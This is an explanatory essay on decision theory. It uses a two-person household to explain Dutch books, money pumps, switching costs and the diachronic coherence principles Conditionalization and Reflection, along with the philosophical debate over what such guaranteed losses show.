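# How agents lose resources through conflicting parts, task switching and inconsistent beliefs

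## What it means for an agent to have parts, and three ways it can lose

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it prefers some outcomes to others and is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. Its preferences compare the outcomes it might end up with, and its credences are degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who packs an umbrella because they have a credence of 0.3 in rain and prefer to stay dry is acting on both.

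Many real agents are a poor match for textbook theory, which usually gives an agent a single ranking of outcomes and a single set of credences. A couple with a joint bank account may disagree about what to spend it on. A person may set an alarm for six, then switch it off and go back to sleep. Since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, philosophers have asked what an agent loses when its beliefs or wants are inconsistent, and economists and AI researchers now ask the same about markets and machines.

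They usually measure the loss against the expected-utility model. In this model, the agent has one credence function, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and one utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

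The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* treats the model as a way of assessing choices, and an agent can meet its standard without calculating expected utility or even having the concept. Representation theorems, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* summarizes, start from the agent's preferences. If those preferences meet certain constraints, we can describe the agent as having numerical beliefs and desires. One constraint is transitivity, which means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People also use this kind of description when they talk about an agent's parts.

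### Parts as a description and parts as machinery

A subagent, or part, is a component of an agent that we can describe as having its own aims, beliefs, or both. The sleeper above has a part that wants another hour of sleep and a part that wants to catch the train. Sotala, who writes about multi-agent models of the mind, allows for both components that act independently and more passive ones, such as sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

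Sometimes the claim that an agent has parts is only about its behaviour. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines an eater who won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Her preferences are incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks one pizza above the other nor treats them as equal. A small improvement to the pizza she isn't holding, such as a few extra olives, therefore doesn't settle the choice. An indifferent eater, by contrast, would swap in either direction as long as swapping was free. Whether incomplete preferences are a fault is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking, though most decision theorists want it to be possible to fill in the gaps without breaking any other requirement.

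This eater behaves just like a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and every swap needs both votes. Wentworth argues that for any preferences that don't run in a circle, some committee of this kind can reproduce them. But the argument uses only the pattern of choices, so it would also hold for an eater with nothing resembling two voters in her head.

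A stronger claim is that the voters really exist. Sotala's essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019) draws on a neuroscientific model in which separate brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, a region that helps select actions. The winning bid suppresses its rivals. For example, hunger keeps a diner at the table, but if a predator comes through the window, the threat system outbids hunger and she runs. On this account, akrasia (acting against one's own better judgment) is a disagreement among these systems. Wentworth would bet that a full scan of a human brain would reveal several negotiating optimizers rather than one, though he suspects that neither picture is complete.

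A commenter in the forum thread *Can I refer to “conflicting motor programs” as “conflicting subagents” instead?* answers with a flat no. The commenter argues that to explain akrasia, it is enough that several programs can be active in parallel and that something manages the conflict, and that calling the programs agents only tempts people to treat parts of themselves as enemies. The objection has some force, because programs can bid against and suppress one another without having beliefs about one another or being able to bargain.

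This matters more for remedying a loss than for calculating it. A trader's profit depends only on which offers the agent accepts. But if the remedy is an agreement between the parts, the agent needs parts that can keep an agreement, or a designer who can rewrite its preferences beforehand.

### A household of two

Ruth and Tom share a bank account, a dinner and a workbench, and with each of these the two must act as one.

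In the first case, Ruth and Tom share a bank account, and either may spend from it alone. Ruth's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Tom's is 0.4. Betting arguments assume that a person's credence sets the price they consider fair, so Ruth thinks $70 is fair for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and Tom thinks $40 is fair. A trader sells Ruth such a ticket for $65 and buys an identical one from Tom for $45. Ruth and Tom each expect to gain $5. But the account loses $20 whether or not it rains, because the tickets' payouts cancel if it rains and neither ticket pays if it stays dry.

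This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. The example of the couple with a joint account and different views of the weather comes from the philosopher David Christensen. Miller (2022) sets out and disputes his argument in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*. Christensen concluded that neither spouse has to be irrational, since two reasonable people can start from different assumptions.

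A single person can also make bets that guarantee a loss. If Ruth had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, she would pay $60 for a ticket on each, spending $120 to get back $100 whatever the weather. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Ruth's are incoherent because credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains how to construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, from any such violation.

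Ruth can also lose money without Tom, if she disagrees with her later self. On Monday her credence in rain on Wednesday is 0.7, and she and the trader both know that it will fall to 0.4 by Tuesday, whatever she learns in between. The trader sells her the ticket for $65 on Monday and buys it back for $45 on Tuesday, so she loses $20. A Dutch strategy is a Dutch book whose bets are made at different times, with some of them depending on what the agent comes to believe. Miller, following Christensen, explains that the couple's Dutch book becomes Ruth's Dutch strategy if we simply replace Tom with her later self.

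Two principles rule out the slide. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) states the first, Conditionalization, as a rule for replacing old credences P with new ones after learning E and nothing more:

P_new(H) = P(H | E)

If Ruth's credence in rain, given a falling barometer, is 0.9 on Monday, then her credence in rain should become 0.9 when she sees the barometer fall. Under the second principle, Reflection, a person's credence in a claim, supposing she will later have credence r in it, should be r. Ruth is certain on Monday that her credence in rain will be 0.4 on Tuesday, so by Reflection it should already be 0.4.

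Preferences can cause the same kind of loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic with three possible contracts. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays a lot more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. Her preferences therefore form a cycle. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes she is back to her original contract and has paid $60. A money pump is a sequence of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know in advance which trades are coming, since losing to somebody better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

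Dinner works differently because either Ruth or Tom can veto a change. The utilities below come from *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), with Ruth and Tom replacing Wentworth and Lorell.

| Pizza | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose Tom and Ruth have a mushroom pizza. The shop will swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni for free, but it makes no other swaps. Tom foresees that once they had the anchovy pizza, Ruth would veto the swap to pepperoni, leaving him with his second-least favorite topping. So he vetoes the first swap and they eat mushroom, although they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

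Mushroom is a dominated outcome, meaning that the agent could have secured another outcome it prefers. For a household, that means one both members prefer. Switching to pepperoni would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. Ruth could have brought it about by promising beforehand not to use her second veto. The pair in Wentworth and Lorell's version sign a similar contract, but its terms are more complicated because their offers arrive at random. If chances to give up anchovy come more often than chances to get it, an unconditional promise is a bad deal for the anchovy-lover, so the contract includes a lottery that evens the two out.

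Ruth wants the workbench for mending bicycles and Tom wants it for building shelves. They have four hours on Saturday, and clearing the bench for the other person takes 15 minutes. If they take turns of an hour, they clear it three times and lose 45 of their 240 minutes. This loss is a switching cost, which is the time, effort or money spent on moving from one task or option to another.

### Telling the three losses apart

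So the household can suffer a sure loss (to the trader), a missed gain (the pepperoni) and friction (at the bench). These overlap a little. A sure loss is also a dominated outcome, because turning down every bet would have been better. But a sure loss leaves the household with less than it started with, and someone else usually has the money. A missed gain is much easier to overlook, because the household still has exactly what it started with and nobody has profited.

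Each of these losses can occur without the other two. If Ruth and Tom agree about pizza and Tom has the bench all day, the trader can still win $20 from them on the weather. If they have identical credences and lose nothing when they switch tasks in the shop, they still end up eating mushroom pizza. They can also lose time to switching when they agree about everything. Suppose they are painting a fence together when the sky clouds over, so they spend 15 minutes carrying the brushes indoors and then start on the hall. Both going outside and coming in were the best plans given what they knew at the time. No trader exploited them, and they did not overlook an option that both would have preferred. A switching cost by itself is therefore poor evidence of inner conflict.

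Much of the damage comes from the rule about who may decide what. If every bet had needed both Ruth's and Tom's approval, Tom would have refused to pay $65 for a ticket he values at $40, and the trader would have made nothing. If either of them could order pizza alone, they would no longer have the veto problem, but they might have a worse one. Ruth would pay a dollar to change pepperoni to anchovy and Tom would pay a dollar to change it back, for as long as the shop kept offering the swaps and neither looked ahead. This would be a money pump, even though neither Ruth nor Tom has cyclic preferences.

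Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, attributes these losses to piecemeal decision, which means deciding on each offer separately instead of choosing once among combinations of offers. If Ruth and Tom had considered the two rain tickets together, they would have seen the missing $20. Rabinowicz argues that any agent who can do the arithmetic and would rather be better off is vulnerable to Dutch books and money pumps only if it decides piecemeal. He concludes that betting arguments give conditional advice, which is that agents who intend to decide piecemeal should have coherent credences and acyclic preferences as a safeguard.

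The same remedy would have secured the household's missed gain, since a single vote between "keep the mushroom" and "go all the way to pepperoni" would have been unanimous. It helps less with friction. Planning the Saturday as a whole might reduce the number of changeovers, but each remaining one would still take 15 minutes. Deciding everything together is fairly easy when the offers arrive at the same moment. When they are spread over time, Rabinowicz notes, commitments may be difficult or impossible to make, and self-control may not extend far enough into the future to keep them.

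### What a theorem, a model and an observation can show

A Dutch book theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, there is some set of bets that the agent would find acceptable and that would cost it money for sure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that breaking the laws of probability "does not guarantee an actual loss." The agent may never meet a clever trader who offers those bets, or may decline to bet. It may even profit. If a muddled trader sold Tom a rain ticket for $35 and bought one from Ruth for $75, the household would gain $40 whatever the weather, with exactly the same disagreement between Tom and Ruth.

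A model estimates the size of the loss, and the estimate is only as good as the conditions the modeller assumed. The workbench is a very simple model. With one-hour turns, the household loses 45 minutes to clearing the bench. If the turns are cut to half an hour and nothing about Ruth or Tom changes, it clears the bench seven times and loses 105 minutes, close to half the day.

Only observation can show how often any of this happens, but behaviour alone rarely makes clear why someone acted. Someone who refuses to swap one pizza for another might have incomplete preferences, prefer the one she has, or distrust the shop. Adding olives to the offered pizza helps a little, since someone who is indifferent should accept a swap that comes with something extra. A refusal then suggests that she isn't indifferent, but it doesn't settle which of the other explanations is right. Likewise, a record of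 someone changing tasks ten times in a morning can show how many minutes the changes took, but whether those minutes were wasted also depends on what the person gained from each change.

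## Bets offered at one time: beliefs that do not fit together

Frank Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wrote that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, and that this person would lose whatever happened. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently. He proved the result in 1937 and called degrees of belief "coherent" if no such book could be made against them.

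According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent will buy or sell tickets at prices equal to its credences, and those credences break the laws of probability, then some set of tickets will lose it money however things turn out. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Conversely, if the credences obey the laws, no finite set of tickets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it separately in 1955. It matters because the threat of a Dutch book would give nobody a reason to obey the laws if everyone were open to one.

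Under the laws of probability, no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and credences are additive. Additivity means that when two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences.

Suppose Ruth's football team is playing tomorrow. Her credence is 0.5 that it will win, 0.3 that it will draw and 0.7 that it will win or draw. A trader sells her a $1 ticket on a win for 50 cents and a $1 ticket on a draw for 30 cents. He also pays her 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins or draws. Ruth has now spent 10 cents more than she has received. If the team wins or draws, she collects $1 from the trader and owes him $1, and if it loses, no ticket pays, so she loses 10 cents whatever the result.

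The same trades work for any two incompatible claims A and B. Write c for Ruth's credences. The payouts always cancel, so her net result is

c(A or B) − c(A) − c(B)

This is a loss whenever her credence in "A or B" is less than the sum of her credences in A and in B. If it is greater, the trader reverses every trade and she loses again, so she is safe only when the two are equal. To exploit a violation of the other laws, he needs just one ticket. If Ruth has a credence of 0.9 that the match will either take place or not, he buys a ticket on that from her for 90 cents and collects a dollar.

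### The theorem as a picture

A graph can show an agent's credence in rain on one axis and its credence in no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0), for rain, and (0, 1), for no rain. The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between them, where the two numbers add up to 1. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 1.2, so they lie off the line.

The same construction works for more claims, with one dimension per claim. Each way the world might be is a point whose coordinates are 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. De Finetti showed that the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points. They form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set.

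Now let q be the agent's list of credences, w the list of ones and zeros for some world, and x a list of how many tickets the agent buys on each claim, with negative numbers for tickets it sells. The tickets cost x·q, which is each number of tickets times its price, added up, and they pay x·w. If q lies outside the convex set, a flat wall fits between the point and the set. This is the separating hyperplane theorem, and the direction in which the wall faces gives a portfolio x with

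x·q > x·w for every world w

The agent therefore pays more than it gets back in every world. Conversely, if q lies inside the set, it is a weighted average of the worlds, so the cost of any portfolio is the same weighted average of its payouts. An average can't be larger than all the values it averages, so in at least one world the agent gets back at least what it paid.

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the portfolio is the pair of tickets that Ruth bought earlier, one on each claim.

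### Two coherent parts and one purse

*Should we agree?* (2022), a blog post on whether groups ought to reach consensus, extends this proof to several people by joining their credences end to end in one long list. Ruth's credence in rain is still 0.7 and Tom's 0.4. If the trader now deals at those prices, he sells Ruth a $1 rain ticket for 70 cents, buys one from Tom for 40 cents, and keeps 30 cents in any weather. (At exactly these prices they are indifferent to trading, so in practice he might have to give up a penny.)

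| Weather | Ruth's trade | Tom's trade | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +30 cents | −60 cents | −30 cents |
| Dry | −70 cents | +40 cents | −30 cents |

Whatever the weather, one of the two wins their bet. Ruth's credences are coherent as long as she gives 0.3 to a dry day, and Tom's are as long as he gives 0.6, so by the converse theorem no trader could guarantee a loss for either of them alone. In the picture, one axis is now Ruth's credence in rain and the other is Tom's. It rains for both or for neither, so the possible worlds are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent pairs lie on the diagonal, where the two agree. Ruth and Tom would be on the diagonal if she moved to 0.4, if he moved to 0.7, or if both moved to 0.55, so we can't tell from the loss who has misjudged the weather.

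The loss also depends on how the household manages its money and bets. If Ruth and Tom kept their money separate, the trader would still make 30 cents, but one of them would make money too and neither would face a sure loss. They could also stop the trader by approving every bet jointly, or by asking each other for a price before dealing with an outsider. Tom would happily sell to Ruth at 55 cents, and the money would stay in their shared account.

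Agreeing on every claim they both have a view on wouldn't be enough to protect them. *Should we agree?* gives the example of one person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and another with a credence of 0.8 in rain and wind together. They have no claim in common, but no single set of coherent credences contains both numbers, because rain with wind can't be more likely than rain. The trader sells the second person a ticket on rain and wind for 80 cents and buys a ticket on rain from the first for 60 cents. The pair loses $1.20 if it rains without wind and 20 cents otherwise. Parts that specialise in different subjects can therefore lose money together without directly contradicting each other.

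The two-person Dutch book goes back to Ryder's *Consequences of a simple extension of the dutch book argument* (1981) and to Donald Gillies, who used it in 1991 to argue about what groups of inquirers should believe. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's version but concludes that the resulting norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended. *Should we agree?* rejects the sure-loss argument for consensus. The second post in the series explains that credences that lose money in one sequence of choices may make up for the loss in others. It proposes judging credences by all the decisions they might guide, weighted by how likely each decision is, and finds a better argument for consensus that way.

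Members of a group may also refuse a bet that seems worth taking given their credences. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009), in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, adapt a puzzle about three players wearing hats of two colours. While the light is off, a trader sells them a ticket for $3 that pays $4 if the hats don't all match. Then he turns on the light, so that each player can see the others' hats, and offers to buy the ticket back for $2. At least one player sees two matching hats, so her credence that the three don't all match is 1/2. The $2 price seems fair to her, and the trader seems certain to make a $1 profit.

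But Bovens and Rabinowicz show that a rational player with that credence wouldn't volunteer to sell, whether she cared about her own winnings or the group's. If all the hats match, every player is in her position, so the group may well make the profitable sale without her. If they don't match, she is the only one who sees a matching pair, and her sale costs $2. Her volunteering is therefore more likely to affect whether a sale happens when the sale would lose money. Players can protect the group by considering what the others would do, without changing their credences.

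### How large is the incoherence?

The trader's profit depends on the size of the tickets as well as on how much Ruth and Tom disagree, so his 30 cents is a poor measure of their disagreement. With $1,000 tickets, he would make $300 from the same credences. If their credences differed by only 0.01, he could make $500 with $50,000 tickets.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane therefore measured incoherence in 2002 by the guaranteed loss relative to the amount staked. De Bona and Finger showed in 2015 that measures of this kind coincide with measures of distance from the coherent set, and that a standard optimization method, linear programming, can compute them. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof for a trader who may deal in one ticket altogether, or in fractions that add up to one:

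largest guaranteed loss = the smallest d such that some coherent credences are within d of the agent's on every claim

To see why, suppose the trader picks a portfolio and an opponent then picks the coherent credences that are worst for him. Because of the set's shape, a minimax theorem guarantees the same result if the opponent moves first. The trader then does best by putting his whole ticket on the claim where the agent's credence is furthest from the opponent's, and he earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks credences that make the largest gap as small as possible.

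For credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.1. Half a ticket on each claim costs 60 cents and pays 50. For Ruth's 0.7 and Tom's 0.4, the nearest point is agreement at 0.55, so the measure is 0.15. The couple is therefore less coherent than the lone bettor, even though each spouse's own credences are coherent. Dividing the loss by the largest single ticket instead of the total would give 0.20 and 0.30, so published figures can be compared only if they use the same scale.

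A trader also has to find the bets that guarantee a loss. He can't do this with any two of Ruth's football tickets, because her credences in a win and a draw add up to less than 1, and neither is higher than her credence in "win or draw". He has to combine all three. Checking many claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of claims grows. Dragonevskiy, writing about language models, therefore considers traders who can combine only a fixed number of claims. Checking credences against these traders remains feasible, and the guaranteed loss never falls as that number rises.

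A score of zero does not show good judgment, though. Someone who was certain that the moon is made of cheese, and of everything that follows from it, would be perfectly coherent.

### Does it matter if nobody places the bets?

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, describes the betting set-up behind the theorem as artificial. The agent announces its odds and promises to accept stakes of any size, and the bettor knows those odds but knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't.

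Outside that set-up, even a willing gambler may have good reason to turn down a combination of bets that each look fair on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. The additivity argument depends on his taking both.

The theorem applies more closely when an agent has to post odds and trade at them against a competent opponent who wants its money. Incoherent odds are then a liability, but the odds the agent should post may differ from what it believes. Suppose it must quote a price for a bet that pays $1 if a mathematical claim is true, and it knows the claim is either provable or refutable but has no idea which. A credence of 1/2 seems reasonable, yet a price of 50 cents guarantees a loss to someone who knows the answer, while a price of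 $0 or $1 has a chance of avoiding one.

The philosopher David Lewis replied that a Dutch book matters because it reveals inconsistent beliefs, not because the agent might lose money. In a passage quoted in Levy (2014), *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, he grants that there are few "sneaky Dutchmen" about and that we can decline to do business with them, but says the book reveals "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". Ruth values a ticket on "win or draw" at 70 cents, but she values a win ticket and a draw ticket at 80 cents together, although the pair pays exactly what the single ticket pays. Her valuations are inconsistent even if she never gambles.

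Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, thinks that this still wrongly locates the defect in how people value bets rather than in their beliefs. He imagines beings with beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought P more likely than "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no valuations that could conflict. On his account, a credence of 2/3 sanctions odds of 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer wants to bet. If someone can work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss at a set of odds, the odds are defective, and so are the beliefs that sanction them. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability and says that it isn't a conclusive proof.

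The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the argument still has a practical element, which is merely left unstated. This objection seems right against the claim that the beliefs alone are at fault, but it is weaker against Lewis's version, which already assumes an agent that values tickets by its credences.

Lewis's reply raises a further problem for an agent with parts. The household values one rain ticket at both 70 cents and 40 cents, but no single person holds both opinions. Whether this is a contradiction depends on whose valuations count as the agent's own. If the household is only two people who share a bank account, they simply disagree. If Ruth and Tom were two systems in one head, and either could spend the agent's money, Armendt's term "divided-mind" inconsistency would describe the fault almost literally.

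A parallel argument scores credences on accuracy instead of using bets. The Brier score, a common penalty, is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Ruth and Tom's penalties add up to 0.45 if it rains and 0.65 if it doesn't. If both moved to 0.55, the totals would fall to 0.405 and 0.605. The pair would therefore improve in either weather but, as with the money, this guarantee applies only to their combined score. Ruth's own penalty in rain would rise from 0.09 to about 0.20, and by her present credences she expects moving to make her less accurate.

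### Incoherent agents who would refuse the bets

An agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain may refuse the bets that are usually said to guarantee her a loss. Pruss (2014) considers an agent with credences like these who can buy a ticket on each claim for $5.50, with a prize of $10 if the claim is true. On the standard reasoning, she values each ticket at 0.6 × $10 = $6, so she buys both, pays $11 and wins $10. Pruss doubts that she would be happy to pay. If she instead weighs the net results of buying one ticket, she has a credence of 0.6 in gaining $4.50 and 0.6 in losing $5.50, which comes to −$0.60, so she refuses. The two calculations disagree because her credences add up to 1.2. She is certain to pay $5.50 for the ticket, but the second calculation weights that price by both credences and so counts it as $6.60.

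Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, works out the general rule. If an agent judges a bet by its net outcomes, weighted by its credences, then the price at which it will both buy and sell a ticket on A is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(not A))

This price equals P(A) only if the agent's credences in A and its denial add up to 1, a condition that Hedden calls Negation Coherence. If both credences are 0.6, each ticket's price is 50 cents per dollar of payout, and the sure loss disappears. The standard argument assumes that prices match credences, so it takes for granted part of what it is meant to prove.

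Hedden also constructs incoherent credences that allow no Dutch book. The example can be recast as a race that one of three horses, Amber, Bramble or Clover, is certain to win. An agent has a credence of 0.7 that Amber will win, and 0 in "Bramble", "Clover" and "Bramble or Clover". It has a credence of 0.8 in "Amber or Bramble", 0.8 in "Amber or Clover", and 0.9 in the claim that one of the three will win. These credences violate additivity and the rule that certainties have a credence of 1. But every claim that would be false if Amber won has a credence of 0. The agent would therefore turn down any bet that lost money if Amber won, because it would give no weight to what the bet paid if another horse won. No set of bets that it accepts can lose money if Amber wins, so none can lose money whichever horse wins.

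One answer is to define a credence as the price at which someone will trade, as de Finetti did. Hedden objects that this makes betting a special case, when a single rule should explain how credences guide every kind of action. But he admits in a footnote that his own rule can give conflicting values when credences are not additive. Suppose someone has credences of 0.2 each in A, B and C, but 0.8 in "B or C", and considers an act worth +3 if A is true and −1 if B or C is true. The act's expected value is 0.2 if B and C are counted separately, but −0.2 if they are counted together. Ramsey had already complained that an incoherent person's choices would depend in this way on how the options were described.

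Hedden's way of escaping a Dutch book does not work for Ruth and Tom. Each of them satisfies Negation Coherence, so Ruth will pay 70 cents and Tom will sell for 40. In this respect, the Dutch book against two coherent parts is more secure than the textbook one against a single incoherent bettor.

### What makes a loss certain

Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but a credence of only 0.8 that her credence is 0.75. A trader who could read her credences would pay her 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence about London is 0.75. Since it is, she would have to pay out the $1 and lose 20 cents, as the trader knew she would. Yet it hardly seems irrational to be unsure of one's exact credence.

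Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, uses the example to argue for a stricter test, borrowed from logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Similarly, she argues, a set of bets shows that someone is incoherent only if it loses money under every interpretation of those words. Charlotte passes, because she would win if "credence" meant something else. Alan fails. He has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are, so he pays $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1, and he would still lose money if "whales" meant pencils. Everyone who breaks the laws of probability still fails Mahtani's test, given the standard link between credences and prices.

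Ruth and Tom's loss also does not depend on how "rain" is defined, as long as they both use the same definition. If Ruth means rain at home and Tom means rain at the airport, their tickets no longer cancel, and the trader may lose money. So before treating two parts as being in conflict, someone has to establish that they are pricing the same claim.

In a later paper, *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani is more pessimistic. A "guaranteed" loss might mean a loss in every possible world, in every world where the agent has its actual credences, or under every interpretation of the words. Which people count as open to a guaranteed loss depends on the reading. For example, on most philosophers' view of names, George Orwell is Eric Blair in every possible world. On the first reading, then, a schoolchild who has never heard of Blair and isn't certain that the two were the same man is open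 to a Dutch book. Mahtani finds no satisfactory way to choose among the readings or combine them, and concludes that the theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. Ruth and Tom would still be 30 cents short on any of these readings, because the household gets nothing overall from a ticket it has both bought and sold.

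## Bets offered over time: how beliefs should be revised

Coherent credences protect an agent from a guaranteed loss when a trader offers all his bets at once. If the trader can come back the next day, the agent's protection also depends on how its credences change overnight. Even if they are coherent on both days, the agent can still accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.5 that the wind will turn west tonight. His credence in rain tomorrow, given a west wind, is 0.6. By Conditionalization, if he wakes to a west wind, his credence in rain should be 0.6. But Tom underreacts to such signs, so he and everyone who knows him expect his credence in rain to be only 0.5.

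David Lewis worked out how to exploit such a habit, and Paul Teller published the method in 1973. In the evening, the trader sells Tom two tickets. The rain ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains, but the trader refunds the price if the wind doesn't turn west. The wind ticket costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if the wind turns west. Both prices match Tom's credences. In the morning, if the wind is in the west, the trader offers to buy back the rain ticket for 50 cents. Tom's credence in rain is then 0.5, so he thinks the offer is fair and sells.

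| | West wind | No west wind |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket | −10 cents (bought at 60, sold at 50) | 0 (refunded) |
| Wind ticket | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The rain ticket alone would earn the trader 10 cents in a west wind and nothing otherwise. With the wind ticket as well, he makes 5 cents whatever happens.

The trader doesn't even need refundable tickets, as Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, shows. He can charge Tom 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a west wind and rain, and another 30 cents for a ticket that pays 60 cents if there is no west wind. The pair costs 60 cents and pays exactly what the refundable ticket pays. Writing E for the evidence and H for the claim in question, the price of such a pair is

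P(H and E) + P(H | E) × P(not E) = P(H | E)

This is why the conditional credence is the fair price of a conditional ticket.

The method works against any known rule that departs from Conditionalization. Let d be the gap between P(H | E) and the credence in H that the agent will adopt on learning E. The trader makes the side ticket pay d if E is true and charges d × P(E) for it. If E is false, the agent loses that charge. If E is true, the agent loses d on the ticket it sells back and gains d − d × P(E) on the side ticket. Either way,

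guaranteed loss = d × P(E)

for each $1 ticket. For Tom, this is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents. If he were going to overreact to the wind, the trader would buy the rain ticket from him in the evening and sell it back at the higher price. The formula also implies that a silly response to very unlikely news costs little. A gap of 0.6 on news with a probability of 0.01 loses Tom just over half a cent.

Skyrms also gives the converse, that an agent with coherent credences who conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss. Suppose Tom will pay 60 cents tomorrow for a rain ticket if the wind is in the west. Buying it then has the same result as buying the refundable ticket tonight. The trader can replace every later trade with an earlier one in this way, so he can achieve nothing in two days that he couldn't achieve in one, and coherent credences already prevent a sure loss within one day.

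The proof assumes that an agent has a publicly known rule for revising its beliefs and will make one of a finite number of observations, all of which it considers possible beforehand. Skyrms stresses that the proof doesn't require anyone to have such a rule. If neither Tom nor the trader could predict how Tom would respond to a west wind, the trader couldn't plan his purchases and sales in advance.

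A parallel argument uses accuracy. Easwaran and Stern explain in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* that an agent who plans to depart from Conditionalization could adopt another plan that it would recognize as more accurate. In Tom's case, the expected Brier penalty, calculated from his evening credences, is 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 in rain on a windy morning and 0.24 for a credence of 0.6.

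### Betting on one's own later opinion

The evidence E can also be a fact about the agent's own mind. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used evidence of this kind to argue for Reflection, the principle that an agent's current credences should defer to its later ones. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* sets out his bets in general form. They are the Lewis–Teller bets, with E changed from "the wind will turn west" to "my credence in H will be r". If E is true, the agent's later credence in H is r by definition. The loss is again the gap multiplied by the probability of E.

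Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, examined and rejected this argument. Rabinowicz reports one of his examples, restated here with rain as the claim and $2 as the unit of money. Ruth suspects that by tomorrow she will be too doubtful about rain. She has a credence of 1/5 that her credence in rain will then be 1/2 or less. Conditional on that, her current credence in rain is 3/4, although Reflection requires it to be at most 1/2.

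The trader sells her a ticket for $2 that pays $10 if her credence falls to 1/2 or less. He also sells her a ticket for $30 that pays $40 if it rains, and agrees to refund the $30 if her credence doesn't fall. If it does fall, he buys the rain ticket back for $20. Each trade is fair or better by Ruth's credences at the time. If her credence stays up, she loses $2 on the first ticket. If it falls, she wins $8 on that ticket and loses $10 on the rain ticket, so she still loses $2 overall.

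But Ruth may be right to distrust her later opinion. Christensen imagines a drug that convinces people they can fly. Suppose Tom is about to take it and expects to be almost certain in an hour that he can fly. Reflection implies that he should be almost certain now. If he sensibly isn't, a trader can buy a ticket on "Tom can fly" from him for a cent and sell it back to him in an hour for 99 cents. It would be better for Tom to avoid this 98-cent loss by leaving his wallet at home than by believing now that he can fly.

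Ordinary forgetting has the same effect. Ruth is practically certain what she had for breakfast today and knows she will be much less certain in a year. She can't satisfy Reflection by remembering better, and it would be absurd to satisfy it by doubting now what she ate.

Christensen's other argument returns to the couple with the joint account. He argues that if a guaranteed loss doesn't show that two people who disagree about the weather are irrational, it doesn't show that one person whose credences change over time is irrational either. This objection doesn't apply to the ordinary Dutch book argument, which concerns a single set of credences.

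### What a person owes to her later self

Darrell Rowbottom replied in 2013 that the couple aren't as blameless as they look. He questioned whether it could be rational for a husband and wife to keep losing their joint savings this way when they could talk to each other, and said that he consults his own wife before investing a significant sum.

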